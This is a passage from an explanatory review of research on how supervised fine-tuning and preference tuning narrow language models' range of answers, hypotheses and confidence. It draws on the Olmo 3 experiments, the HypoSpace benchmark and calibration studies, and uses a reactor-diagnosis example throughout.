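None of the four measures in the experiment sorts replies by the cause they name, and the measures can move in opposite directions. On creative writing, the Think model's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity still reused the same emotional arcs and types of opening in stories. Measures of wording and embeddings do not directly examine these patterns.

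### The part played by the training data

The Think and Instruct lines use the same methods in the same order, so the methods alone cannot explain why one line lost most of its variety at SFT and the other lost much more of it at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues point to the data. The Think line's SFT used about 2.3 million examples, with answers from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line's SFT used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three versions of GPT. Instruct SFT started from the already narrowed Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the variety that model had lost.

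That recovery is the best evidence in the experiment that SFT data can widen the range of a model's answers as well as narrow it. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the Instruct examples also left out the reasoning and added other kinds of task. The researchers advise developers to draw SFT answers from more than two models. They did not test this advice directly by training two otherwise identical models, one on answers from two teachers and the other on answers from ten.

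The two lines ended at nearly the same level by different routes. Skipping DPO would have preserved very little variety in the Think line, but in the Instruct line the model might have entered the final stage with 62% of the base model's variety instead of 39%. How much preference tuning reduces variety therefore depends on the training before it, so a figure such as "DPO removes 4%" can't be generalized to other training sequences.

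DPO slightly increased the variety of answers on three of the mathematics and code tasks in the Think line, and on GSM8K in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO can partly correct an SFT model whose answers have become too narrow.

The preference data in Olmo 3 differ from the human judgments that the typicality bias argument is about. The Think line uses a recipe called Delta Learning, which pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model. The Instruct line adds pairs judged by a GPT model. These experiments can therefore show what DPO does with such data, but they are weak evidence about how much human judges' tastes narrow a model.

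*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that links preference data to sameness more directly. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) traced the names, settings and professions that recur in language models' stories to the preference data rather than to the base models' training text.

### Losing errors or losing alternatives

When a model stops giving wrong answers, its answers become less varied, and this loss of variety is desirable. Karouzos and colleagues separated it from a loss of variety among correct answers, or narrowing, on six tasks where a program can check the answers. They measured the variety among all 16 answers to a prompt, then among only the correct ones. For example, if variety falls by 0.10 among all the answers and by 0.06 among the correct ones, about 60% of the loss is narrowing and the rest comes from the removal of errors.

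The share of the loss due to narrowing depended heavily on the task. It was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions about format. It was 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems (MBPP) and less than 10% on another (HumanEval), so most of what disappeared on HumanEval was faulty code. Among correct answers, the Think model kept more variety than the Instruct model, even though SFT had reduced its overall variety more sharply.

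The remaining variety is useful in practice. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already often right and partly because its 16 answers were nearly the same. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of problems on the first try and Instruct solved 81.2%, but with 16 tries Instruct solved 98.2% and Think 95.7%.

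On TruthfulQA, taking the most common answer made every model less accurate, because that answer was often the misconception the question was meant to expose. An operator who asks about the reactor 16 times and trusts the majority answer could be misled in the same way.

The reactor case has no answer key, so no one could divide the loss this way until an engineer had found the fault. Dropping an explanation based on the phase of the moon would count as removing an error, while dropping the runaway reaction would count as narrowing if it was a realistic possibility. A judge who sees only the text might treat both as the same kind of improvement.

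### Switching off the reasoning

Reasoning before answering could itself push the Think model's answers toward the same conclusion. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning block, which made the model answer immediately. Its accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on geometry problems. Its answers still varied little on most tasks, and the researchers conclude that training had built the narrowing into the model's weights.

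They also state that switching off the reasoning never brought variety back, but their scores for summaries contradict this. On Reddit posts, the finished Think model's variety rose from 0.161 to 0.323 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.353. On longer news articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, against 0.279 for the base model. The news summaries also became much worse, so some of the extra variety probably consists of poor summaries. The claim holds better for mathematics, code and contested questions, where variety barely changed.

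The experiment measured only the final answers, after removing the reasoning text. A Think model that mentioned a runaway reaction in its reasoning but left it out of its final answer would score the same as one that never mentioned it.

### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The tuned versions were Meta's own assistant and three checkpoints from Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe that applies SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning.

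They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. All the tuned models favored 7, as people tend to, and the Meta assistant gave it most of the time. The tuned models' answers departed from an even spread by roughly ten times as much as the base model's, or more. The SFT checkpoint was the least skewed of the tuned models. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have strengthened an existing preference.

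When the researchers asked for ten numbers in a single reply, the skew shrank. At 70 billion parameters, three of the four tuned models came closer to an even spread than the base model did, partly because they avoided repeats. Their lists most often had no repeats, while truly random lists and the base model's lists most often had three. Avoiding repeats makes the lists less random, but it would be useful in a list of possible faults, where repeating a fault adds nothing. Asking repeatedly for a single answer may therefore understate how many possibilities a tuned model can still produce.

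West and Potts also had the models play two games in which predictable players do worse. The opponent could see the probability of each of the model's moves and played the best reply to the most likely one. In hide and seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places and the opponent searched one. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70B models.

| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
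|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu after reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's assistant | −50.1 | −38.0 |

SFT and DPO both made the model easier to predict. In hide and seek, the model lost 45 points after SFT and another 36 after DPO, while in rock paper scissors it lost about twice as many after DPO as after SFT. The last stage changed little. Similarly, in the Instruct line of Olmo 3, preference tuning caused a substantial further loss after SFT. However, the games test whether a model can randomize, which is a different skill from thinking of an unusual explanation.

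The poetry test gives more direct evidence of what judges reward. The base model, the fully tuned Tülu model and Meta's assistant each wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics. People made 720 pairwise comparisons of the poems, choosing the more original poem in some, the more pleasant in others and the one they preferred in the rest. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics. It wrote the most preferred poem on one topic and the most pleasant on none.

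Originality had almost no correlation with judges' preferences (the average rank correlation was −0.08), while pleasantness correlated with preference at 0.34. Typicality bias would predict a clearer penalty for originality, although four small contests could easily miss a moderate one. The base model's poems still ranked low for preference overall. Tuning on such judgments could therefore make original poems rarer by rewarding pleasant ones, even if no judge disliked originality itself.

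### Stories, stage by stage

*Narrative Flattening* followed a single 32B OLMo model through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Li and colleagues took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story off at four points, and each checkpoint wrote five continuations from each point.

For the *New Yorker* stories, variation in style among the five continuations of a single opening fell to 83% of the base model's level after SFT, and to 37–43% after DPO and RLVR. Most of the narrowing came from preference tuning, as in *Mind the Gap*. The model's stories also shifted topic more evenly after training. On a measure of this unevenness, human writers scored 0.105, the base model 0.096, the SFT model 0.089 and the later checkpoints 0.081.

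The final model's continuations also varied less with the source of the text being continued. Sentences expressing surprise, curiosity or conflict made up 41% of the *New Yorker* continuations that people wrote and 23% of those from the public website. In the final model's continuations, the gap between the highest and lowest of the three sources shrank from 17.8 points to 3.3. Kirk and colleagues had found a similar sameness across different prompts in summaries.

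Li and colleagues also compared the base and finished versions of three other models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In all three, the finished version wrote fewer emotionally charged sentences and moved between topics more evenly. Style narrowed less consistently. The pattern is therefore not limited to OLMo, but comparing only base and finished versions cannot show how much each training stage contributed to it.

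### When the base model is too varied

All these losses are measured against a base model, which may be a poor standard. In the *New Yorker* test, the style of the base model's continuations varied about six times as much from story to story as the style of the human originals. After SFT the ratio was 0.84, close to the human level, and after DPO it was 0.49. Conflict appeared in 47% of the base model's sentences, 20% of the human writers' and 7.5% of the final model's. The early part of the loss therefore corrected an excess, and later training took the model too far below the human level.

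*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* turns this idea into a measurement called the collision gap. The gap is the chance that two of a model's answers coincide, minus the same chance for the population the model is supposed to match. A positive gap means the model's answers are too uniform, and a negative gap means they are too varied.

For the four reactor answers before tuning, the chance of a match is $0.70^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.08^2 + 0.02^2$, or about 0.54. If plant records showed that the four faults occur 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the time, two faults drawn from the records would match with probability of about 0.37. The gap would be +0.17, and the model's answers would vary too little. If the true shares were 90%, 7%, 2% and 1%, the probability of a match in the records would be about 0.82. The gap would then be −0.28, and a training stage that narrowed the model's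 answers could make them more realistic.

The paper also presents evidence that fine-tuning does not inevitably make a model too uniform. In the experiments, more data from the target population brought the models' variety closer to the target, and all four models improved when the researchers tested them on the same problems before and after training. This result concerns SFT on examples from the population to be matched. It does not show that preference tuning avoids the problem, because a training signal based on choices between answers does not specify how often each answer should appear.

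The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* examines whether researchers could use a language model in place of a group of human volunteers. That would work only if the model could reproduce the differences between individuals. The experimenters simulated groups of people with ten open models, varying either the temperature or the prompt. They compared these groups with human data on which colors people associate with words and how similar they judge two concepts to be. Models aligned with human or AI feedback showed less conceptual diversity than models without such alignment.

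This test comes closer to measuring differences in ideas than a measure of writing style does. But two people can connect a word with different colors without either being wrong, whereas if two engineers each blame a different single fault for the heat, at most one can be right. The test also compares aligned models with unaligned ones, so we can't use it to determine how much each training stage contributed.

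### More good answers to choose from

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that variety has limited practical value unless the answers are also good. They propose measuring "effective semantic diversity", the variety in meaning among answers that pass a quality threshold. Preference-tuned models scored higher on this measure than models without preference tuning, whereas studies usually find that preference tuning reduces diversity.

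For example, suppose the reactor operator asks a base model for an explanation 20 times. Twelve replies go off topic or stop partway, and the other eight name four plausible causes. A tuned model gives 20 usable replies that name five causes. Its usable replies are more repetitive, with an average of four per cause instead of two, but the operator gets a longer list of causes to check. The base model would probably still score higher on average distance between replies, because its rambling replies are unlike any of the others.

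This result is the strongest evidence against treating a fall in raw variety as a loss of ideas, but it doesn't hold for every task. On the checkable tasks in the Olmo 3 experiment, the base model's correct answers contained about 1.7 effectively distinct solutions, while the tuned models mostly had between 1.3 and 1.6, even though they gave many more correct answers. Mathematics problems often have one dominant method, so extra correct answers tend to repeat it. Whether diagnosis behaves more like mathematics or like open-ended writing probably depends on how many plausible causes there are.

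A quality threshold can also hide a loss of unusual hypotheses. If the judge who sets the threshold considers a runaway reaction far-fetched, replies that name it count as low quality, and a model that never gives them scores no worse. This risk is small for ordinary requests but greater for unusual hypotheses, because the quality judgment may contain the bias that the researcher is trying to detect.

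### The effect of the chat format

Tuned models usually receive prompts in a chat template, a fixed format that uses special markers to separate the user's words from the assistant's, while base models usually receive plain text. The template alone could narrow the answers, because SFT trains the model to give a certain kind of reply after those markers.

In experiments on story completion and free writing, templates significantly limited the range of outputs, and a high temperature did not remove the effect. The experimenters also fine-tuned the same model with several prompt formats. Keeping the same format after training mattered for tasks with a strict structure, such as mathematics, but made little difference for tasks that depend mainly on knowledge.

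Prompt format seriously complicates any comparison between a base model and its SFT version. Li and colleagues gave their base model the raw opening of a story and gave the later checkpoints an instruction in a chat template. They warn that the first step of their comparison therefore changes both the training and the format. West and Potts also used each model's own format. Some of the loss that these experiments attribute to SFT may therefore come from the template.

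The same objection is weaker against the evidence on preference tuning. The SFT and DPO checkpoints in *Narrative Flattening* used the same template, so the fall in style variation from 83% to about 40% of the base level cannot come from a change of format. The template might still affect the result if DPO strengthens the model's tendency to answer in one way whenever the template's markers appear. Comparing both checkpoints with and without the template could detect this.

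### Larger models and different tasks

The main stage-by-stage results come from models with 7, 32 and 70 billion parameters. The leading companies do not release base versions of their strongest models or the checkpoints in between, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on them. There is little evidence on how model size affects the results. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, from Apple, found that the loss of variety in meaning that accompanies post-training is greater in larger models. In the random-number test, the 70B models were more skewed than the 8B ones, but this was true of the base models too, so tuning is not the only cause. Frontier models also go through different mixtures of training, and the two Olmo 3 lines show how much the mixture can change the result.

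The tasks tested leave a larger gap, because most of the evidence for a strong effect of DPO comes from stories, summaries and games. A story has no correct ending, so a narrower range of endings makes a model's stories less interesting but not wrong. A summary has to stick to its source, which leaves little room for rival accounts. In a diagnosis, several causes fit the evidence and only one may be true, so a model that narrows its answers too early can miss the true one. TruthfulQA partly resembles diagnosis in this way. On that benchmark, DPO sharply reduced variety in meaning in one line of one 7B model but hardly changed the logical measure.

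## Benchmark tests: how many explanations do models propose?

Researchers can measure what share of the possible explanations a model proposes only if they can list them all. Nobody has such a list for a real reactor. *HypoSpace*, a benchmark from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, therefore uses small artificial problems whose data fit several explanations, and a program that finds every one. The model usually gets as many attempts as there are explanations, so to propose them all it must make no errors or repeats.

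### A puzzle with five right answers

In one of the benchmark's three tasks, the model works out which variables affect which. Here is a version small enough to solve by hand. An engineer turns a valve on the reactor and sees both the pressure and the temperature change. An arrow from one quantity to another means that the first affects the second directly, and the arrows may not form a loop. Five diagrams explain the observation:

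- valve → pressure, and valve → temperature
- the same two arrows, plus pressure → temperature
- the same two arrows, plus temperature → pressure
- valve → pressure → temperature
- valve → temperature → pressure

If the engineer then changes the pressure directly and the temperature changes too, only two diagrams remain. In both, the valve affects the pressure and the pressure affects the temperature, but in only one does the valve also affect the temperature directly. Changing the temperature as well wouldn't distinguish them, because the temperature doesn't affect anything else in either diagram.

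The benchmark's own puzzles have four to six variables. The model receives a list of which variable the experimenter disturbed in each trial and which others responded. It proposes one diagram per attempt, and a program checks whether that diagram would produce every observed response. Two diagrams count as the same only if all their arrows match.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at the puzzle above. It gives the chain valve → pressure → temperature three times, another correct diagram once and a wrong diagram once. Four of the five attempts fit the data, so its validity is 80%. Its five attempts include three different diagrams, counting the wrong one, so its uniqueness is 60%. It finds two of the five correct diagrams, so its coverage is 40%.

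The other two tasks use the same scores. In the block task, the model gets a top view showing which squares of a grid hold blocks, and proposes structures that match this view. If three squares hold blocks and each stack can be up to three blocks high, 27 structures fit. In the genetics task, the model proposes logical formulas, such as "the mother has it and the father does not", that predict whether offspring show a trait.

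### What the models found

The table shows the average coverage on the hardest of the original settings.

| Model | Causal graphs | Block structures | Genetic formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99% | 99% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 95% | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 85% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% | 49% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 14% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 6% | 11% |

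GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 did so well on the first two tasks that the researchers gave them larger problems. When there were 160 correct causal graphs to find, every graph they proposed was still valid, but coverage fell to 71% for GPT-5, 72% for Gemini and 58% for Grok. When there were 125 correct block structures, coverage was 75% for GPT-5, 65% for Gemini and 79% for Grok. Coverage fell short only because the models repeated answers they had already given.

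GPT-4o had the same trouble on much smaller problems. On the six-variable graphs, 73% of its proposals fit the data, but it repeated itself so often that it covered only 7% of the correct explanations. Llama 3.3 covered 2%, mainly because only a tenth of its proposals fit the data. A low coverage score can therefore mean that a model repeats a few explanations or that it rarely finds correct ones.

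The paper also describes the same collapse in a test on real data about six yeast genes, but the scores don't support that description well. GPT-5 and Grok 4 found every explanation on the benchmark's list, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini found 86% of them, and the other three models proposed nothing that fit the data.

The tested model versions date from May 2024 to August 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how today's best models would do. They are more useful for showing that a model can propose only explanations that fit the data and still miss many others that also fit.

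### Why unlikely explanations go missing

*HypoSpace* gives a formula for the coverage to expect from independent attempts. Let $M$ be the number of explanations that fit the data, $N$ the number of attempts, and $p_i$ the probability that one attempt gives explanation $i$. All $N$ attempts miss that explanation with probability $(1-p_i)^N$, so

$$\text{expected coverage} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(1-(1-p_i)^N\right).$$

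The table applies this to an operator who asks about the reactor ten times, each time in a new conversation. It uses the original shares and the two reweighted sets from the theory of preference tuning. Each entry is the chance that at least one of the ten answers names the cause.

| Cause | Before tuning | With typicality bias | With a lower reward for the runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
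| Blocked pump | 89% | 54% | 90% |
| Impure reagent | 57% | 11% | 57% |
| Runaway reaction | 18% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Average number of causes named | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

With typicality bias, the operator sees about one fewer cause in ten answers. To have an even chance of seeing the runaway reaction, the operator would need about 35 answers before tuning and about 930 afterwards. The last column shows that coverage, like overall variety, hardly changes when training removes only the runaway reaction.

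The formula doesn't describe the benchmark's own results, though, because the attempts there don't seem to be independent. The paper calls them independent where it defines the scores, but according to its task descriptions, each new prompt includes the model's earlier proposals. The results fit the task descriptions. GPT-5 found 99% of 27 block structures, whereas a model that chose among them with equal probability would find only 64% in 27 independent attempts, because it would sometimes repeat itself by chance.

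If the larger tests worked the same way, GPT-5 could see its earlier answers and still repeated itself in 29% of its attempts at the 160 graphs. That looks worse than the same repeat rate would in independent attempts, where even perfectly balanced choices would avoid repeats only 63% of the time. But checking a new graph against a hundred old ones tests record-keeping as well as imagination, so some of the repeats may come from losing track.

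### More randomness, more attempts

A model might propose a wider range of explanations than it does by default if it chose its words more randomly or made more attempts. The researchers tested both changes with three models on the hardest genetics problems.

At temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0, GPT-4o's coverage was 9%, 14% and 11%, Claude Opus 4's was 23%, 17% and 25%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 46%, 50% and 50%. These differences mostly fall within the spread of scores at each setting. Widening or narrowing the range of likely words the models could choose from made no consistent difference either.

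Tripling the number of attempts raised Opus's coverage by 2 points but lowered GPT-4o's by 1 and Gemini's by 10. Extra attempts cannot remove an explanation already found, so the declines must come from variation between runs or from the growing list of earlier answers in the prompt. The paper concludes that the models are biased toward a narrow region of the possible explanations, and that more randomness mostly produces more explanations from that region. This is sound evidence that raising the temperature does little to correct the bias on this task, but weaker evidence about fresh conversations, where each new attempt gives a rare answer another chance to appear.

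### A preference for simple explanations

The explanations that models miss are mostly the complicated ones. Of GPT-4o's valid six-variable graphs, 93% had three arrows or fewer, compared with 47% for GPT-5, which found nearly all the correct graphs. In the hardest genetics setting, no model found any of the correct formulas with four or five operators (logical words such as "and", "or" and "not").

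To counter this, the researchers told each model exactly how complex its next answer should be. Grok 4 then found 17% of the complex formulas, up from none, and GPT-4o's overall coverage rose from 5% to 14%. But GPT-5's coverage fell from 39% to 31%, because attempts at complex formulas replaced attempts at simple ones, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 26% to 6%. The method also divided the attempts according to how many correct formulas exist at each level of complexity, information that an engineer diagnosing a real fault would not have.

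Preferring simple explanations is often good practice, and the genetics task may penalize it unfairly. The program that removes duplicates merges only a few kinds of rearrangement, such as "A and B" with "B and A". It counts "A and B" and "not (not A or not B)" as different hypotheses, although they always make the same prediction.

To study how models decide to stop, the researchers gave three models a genetics problem with one observation and 40 correct formulas, and asked them to explain their reasoning. The 40 formulas express at most eight distinct rules, because a rule with two yes-or-no inputs can behave in only 16 ways and one observation rules out half of them. GPT-4o stopped after nine formulas, explaining that it had covered the possibilities. Gemini stopped at 23 and Grok at 22, explaining that they had given enough. The paper calls this false convergence, but a model that stopped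 early could have missed very little that any experiment would detect.

The formulas could still represent different biological mechanisms, as the researchers intend. But the graph and block results are stronger evidence for a question about overlooked causes, because different graphs or structures represent different claims about the world.

### Training a model on the benchmark

*HypoSpace* suggests that training objectives based on likelihood and preferences produce the concentrated answers it measures, but it can't test this because it compares finished models. Sinha and colleagues came closer to testing it by training a language model on the benchmark's tasks in different ways.

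They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores a group of attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. After ordinary training, the model covered 16% of the causal graphs, 32% of the block structures and 10% of the genetic formulas. They then made one change to the method, dividing each answer's reward by the share of the group that gave the same answer, so that a rare correct answer receives a larger reward than a common one. Coverage rose to 44%, 90% and 61%.

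For example, suppose a valid graph is worth 1 point and the group has 16 attempts. If eight attempts produce the same valid graph, each gets 2 points. A valid graph that appears only once gets 5, because the method caps the bonus to keep training stable. The gain depends on settings such as group size. With groups of four attempts, coverage of the causal graphs was only 18%, barely better than after ordinary training.

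Both versions used the same reward definitions and KL penalty, so the gap shows that how training credits rare answers can greatly change how many hypotheses a model proposes. However, the experiment did not use preference tuning. The main results also don't include a score for the model before training, so ordinary training may have narrowed the model's answers or just failed to widen them.

### Ten models instead of one

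An operator who distrusts one model's list might consult several. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, tested how much this helps with real research questions. They took 50 papers from a workshop on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. They had each of twelve models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI read every paper and propose one new hypothesis that went beyond its findings, and repeated this ten times per paper.

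The researchers used the Vendi score to estimate the effective number of distinct hypotheses in sets of ten. Ten hypotheses from one model about a materials paper counted as 2.9 distinct ones. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised the score only to 3.6. For biology, the same change raised it from 2.6 to 3.1.

Ten hypotheses about ten *different* papers scored 6.5 in materials science and 7.4 in biology, not 10, because the embeddings behind the score place any two hypotheses about batteries, for example, fairly close together. The score for ten models on one paper was far lower, so consulting more models added little variety by this measure.

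The researchers also had the models infer the hypothesis behind each paper from a summary of its experiments, a task with one intended answer. As expected, the models agreed more closely on this task. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, answers from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.77 for the materials papers, compared with 0.64 for new hypotheses. New hypotheses from different companies' models were almost as similar as two from the same model, which scored 0.72.

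Bisht and colleagues present this as consistent with their view that preference tuning pushes models toward consensus. But we would also expect it if tuning had no effect, because the models learned from much of the same published text, and some may have learned from one another's outputs. They were also all given the same paper and told to build on a gap or open question that it identified. Many papers name only a few such gaps, usually near the end, and a base model given the same paper would have the same few to choose from.

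The experiment has no human comparison, and ten scientists who followed those instructions might also produce similar proposals. The score also does not distinguish proposals that share a topic from proposals that make the same claim. "Heat treatment raises conductivity" and "heat treatment lowers conductivity" would probably score as similar because they use nearly the same words, even though they predict opposite results.

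Asking for one hypothesis at a time may also make the models' range of ideas look narrower than it is. Asking for one answer at a time seems to have had this effect in West and Potts's random-number test. A scientist who asks for ten different hypotheses at once might get more variety.

### The missing comparison with base models

Neither benchmark study includes the base versions of its models, so neither can show what preference tuning changed. On *HypoSpace*, the reasoning models, which go through extensive post-training, generally cover more explanations than GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Extensive post-training evidently doesn't prevent wide coverage, at least when a prompt asks for alternatives. But the models also differ in size, data and how much they reason before answering, and the reasoning models' reinforcement learning may have made up for any coverage lost during preference tuning.

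No published experiment appears to give a base model and its preference-tuned version the same hypothesis-generation task. Karouzos and colleagues compared models across the relevant training stages, but on tasks such as mathematics, code, summaries and stories.

*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 60 papers on abductive reasoning, which means reasoning from an observation to an explanation of it. The paper separates generating hypotheses from selecting the best one, and also reports a benchmark of models of different sizes from several families. Its comparisons cover task type, model size and family, metric and dataset, but not training stage, so they don't test the effect of preference tuning.

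One dataset in that benchmark deals directly with unusual explanations. In *UNcommonsense Reasoning*, Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023) collected about 20,000 short situations with unlikely outcomes and asked for explanations that made the outcomes believable. In one, the electricity fails as a band begins to play, yet people end up dancing in a well-lit room. A crowdworker wrote that the people had found the light switch. GPT-4 wrote that someone in the audience had a powerful flashlight and the band kept playing acoustically.

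GPT-4's explanations were more detailed than the crowdworkers' but less diverse. Other crowdworkers slightly preferred GPT-4's explanations for one set of situations (32% to 31%, with the rest ties) and clearly preferred them for the other (43% to 19%). They liked a combination best, in which a person supplied the idea and GPT-4 filled in the details. In the first set, they judged the combined version at least as good as GPT-4's in 77% of the moderately unlikely cases and 91% of the most unlikely ones, so human ideas seem to have helped most when the outcome was least likely.

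If judges prefer detailed explanations, tuning will favor the ones the model can develop well. But Zhao and colleagues compared a finished GPT-4 with many different people, so their results don't show whether the base model would have offered a wider range of explanations. Their task also gave the model a strange outcome to explain, whereas the reactor operator needs a model to suggest a strange cause even when an ordinary one would explain what happened.

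*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) includes a small test of further preference tuning on Qwen3-8B, a model that had already had post-training. The researchers assigned the model numbered roles, such as "role 3", and trained it with rewards for both quality and variety. They also trained a version without the variety reward, using a reward model's judgment of quality as the main signal. This version gave less varied answers to open-ended chat prompts than the original model did with the same role prompts. The result supports the idea that preference-based rewards reduce variety, but chat prompts rarely ask for rival explanations of data.

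The variety reward raised Qwen3-8B's effective number of distinct answers from 1.9 to 4.9 on HypoBench, a test of proposing hypotheses from datasets, when the model answered without reasoning first. Quality ratings fell slightly, from 4.03 to 3.80. On a task that asks for the title and abstract of a plausible future paper, the number of distinct answers rose only from 1.9 to 2.1. The model's narrow default range of answers on HypoBench was therefore not fixed, whatever had caused it.

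The missing experiment looks feasible, since the *HypoSpace* code and the Olmo 3 checkpoints are public. Base models often don't follow instructions, so researchers would have to show every checkpoint the same worked examples and compare coverage after equal numbers of valid proposals. Otherwise, malformed graphs would lower a base model's coverage even if its valid proposals were just as varied. Researchers would probably also have to start with the easiest puzzles, since Llama 3.3 got only 30% of its graphs right even with four variables, despite being much larger than the 7B Olmo 3 and already trained to follow instructions.

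## Measurements of confidence: how belief is spread over rival explanations

A model that lists a runaway reaction among the possible causes may still assign it almost no probability, so researchers need to measure probabilities as well as count the hypotheses it proposes. Most studies of confidence measure only how sure a model is of its best answer, not how it divides the rest of its belief among the rivals.

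### Calibration and the log score

A forecaster is calibrated if the things it considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three signs of a language model's confidence: the probabilities it assigns to words, the figures it states when asked, and behavior such as hedging. Researchers can also count how often repeated answers agree. A model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly on another.

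The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that were right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. Suppose a model is 90% confident in 100 answers and gets 70 right, and is 60% confident in another 100 and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so the ECE is 0.10.

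Because this version of ECE checks only the top answer, a model can score perfectly while dividing the remaining probability badly. For example, if the sensor is at fault in 70% of cases and the model always gives it 70%, the ECE is zero whether the model spreads the other 30% sensibly over three causes or puts it all on the pump.

The log score measures the whole spread of belief. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that a reasoner gave to the true explanation. If the runaway was the cause, a credence of 2% scores −3.9 and a credence of 0.014% scores −8.9. Reasoners get the best average score when their credences match how often each cause occurs.

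### Why a small credence matters

Suppose a second thermometer confirms the heat, and the temperature is climbing faster every minute. Let this evidence be 100 times likelier under a runaway than under any of the other causes. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of a runaway by 100:

$$\frac{P(\text{runaway} \mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{other cause} \mid \text{evidence})} = 100 \times \frac{P(\text{runaway})}{P(\text{other cause})}.$$

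A credence of 2% means odds of 2 to 98. The evidence multiplies those odds by 100, to 200 to 98, which raises the credence to 67%. If typicality bias had first cut the credence to 0.07%, the same evidence would raise it only to about 7%.

The table treats the three sets of percentages from the theory of preference tuning as credences and compares them, on the assumption that the four faults actually occur 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of the time.

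| Credences | Runaway before the evidence | Runaway after the evidence | ECE (top answer) | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 2% | 67% | 0 | −0.85 |
| With typicality bias | 0.07% | 7% | 0.21 | −1.08 |
| With a lower reward for the runaway | 0.014% | 1.4% | 0.014 | −0.93 |

The last row would be the most dangerous for the operator, but its ECE is almost perfect. Its log score is worse, but only because of the 2% of cases in which a runaway happens, so a short test could easily miss the problem.

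A very small credence delays recognition of the danger but doesn't rule it out, as a credence of exactly zero would, whatever the evidence. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the 7% to 88%, though a runaway leaves little time to wait for it. A sensible operator would already act on a 7% chance of an explosion if the model reported it.

All of this assumes that the reweighted answer frequencies are also the model's credences, which the theory does not establish. A tuned model might name the sensor in 91% of its answers and still put the chance of a runaway at 2% when asked. Similarly, some instruction-tuned models can describe an even distribution over options but cannot sample from it.

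Even a stated probability of 2% doesn't determine how a model will respond to new evidence. The estimate could be based on one runaway in 50 past faults or on 20 in 1,000. If two of the next ten faults are runaways, the first estimate should rise to 5% and the second only to 2.2%. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) develops Bayesian standards of this kind for testing language models, separating the content of a belief from the weight of evidence behind it.

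### Confidence before and after preference tuning

The best-known early evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which reported that calibration worsened after post-training, meaning that the model's confidence became a poorer guide to when it was right. The base model and the model tuned with RLHF were equally accurate on average on multiple-choice exams, so the exams showed no loss of knowledge. OpenAI did not publish the details of its training, so outsiders cannot determine how much of the decline in calibration came from preference tuning and how much from SFT.

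Few developers have followed OpenAI's example of reporting calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3. They argue that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration, but theirs is a position paper that relies on earlier experiments.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They ran more than 650 tests on base and instruction-tuned models from four families, using trivia and mathematics questions. For each question, they drew 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. When answering directly, nearly all the base models were well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters. The instruction-tuned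 models were often overconfident.

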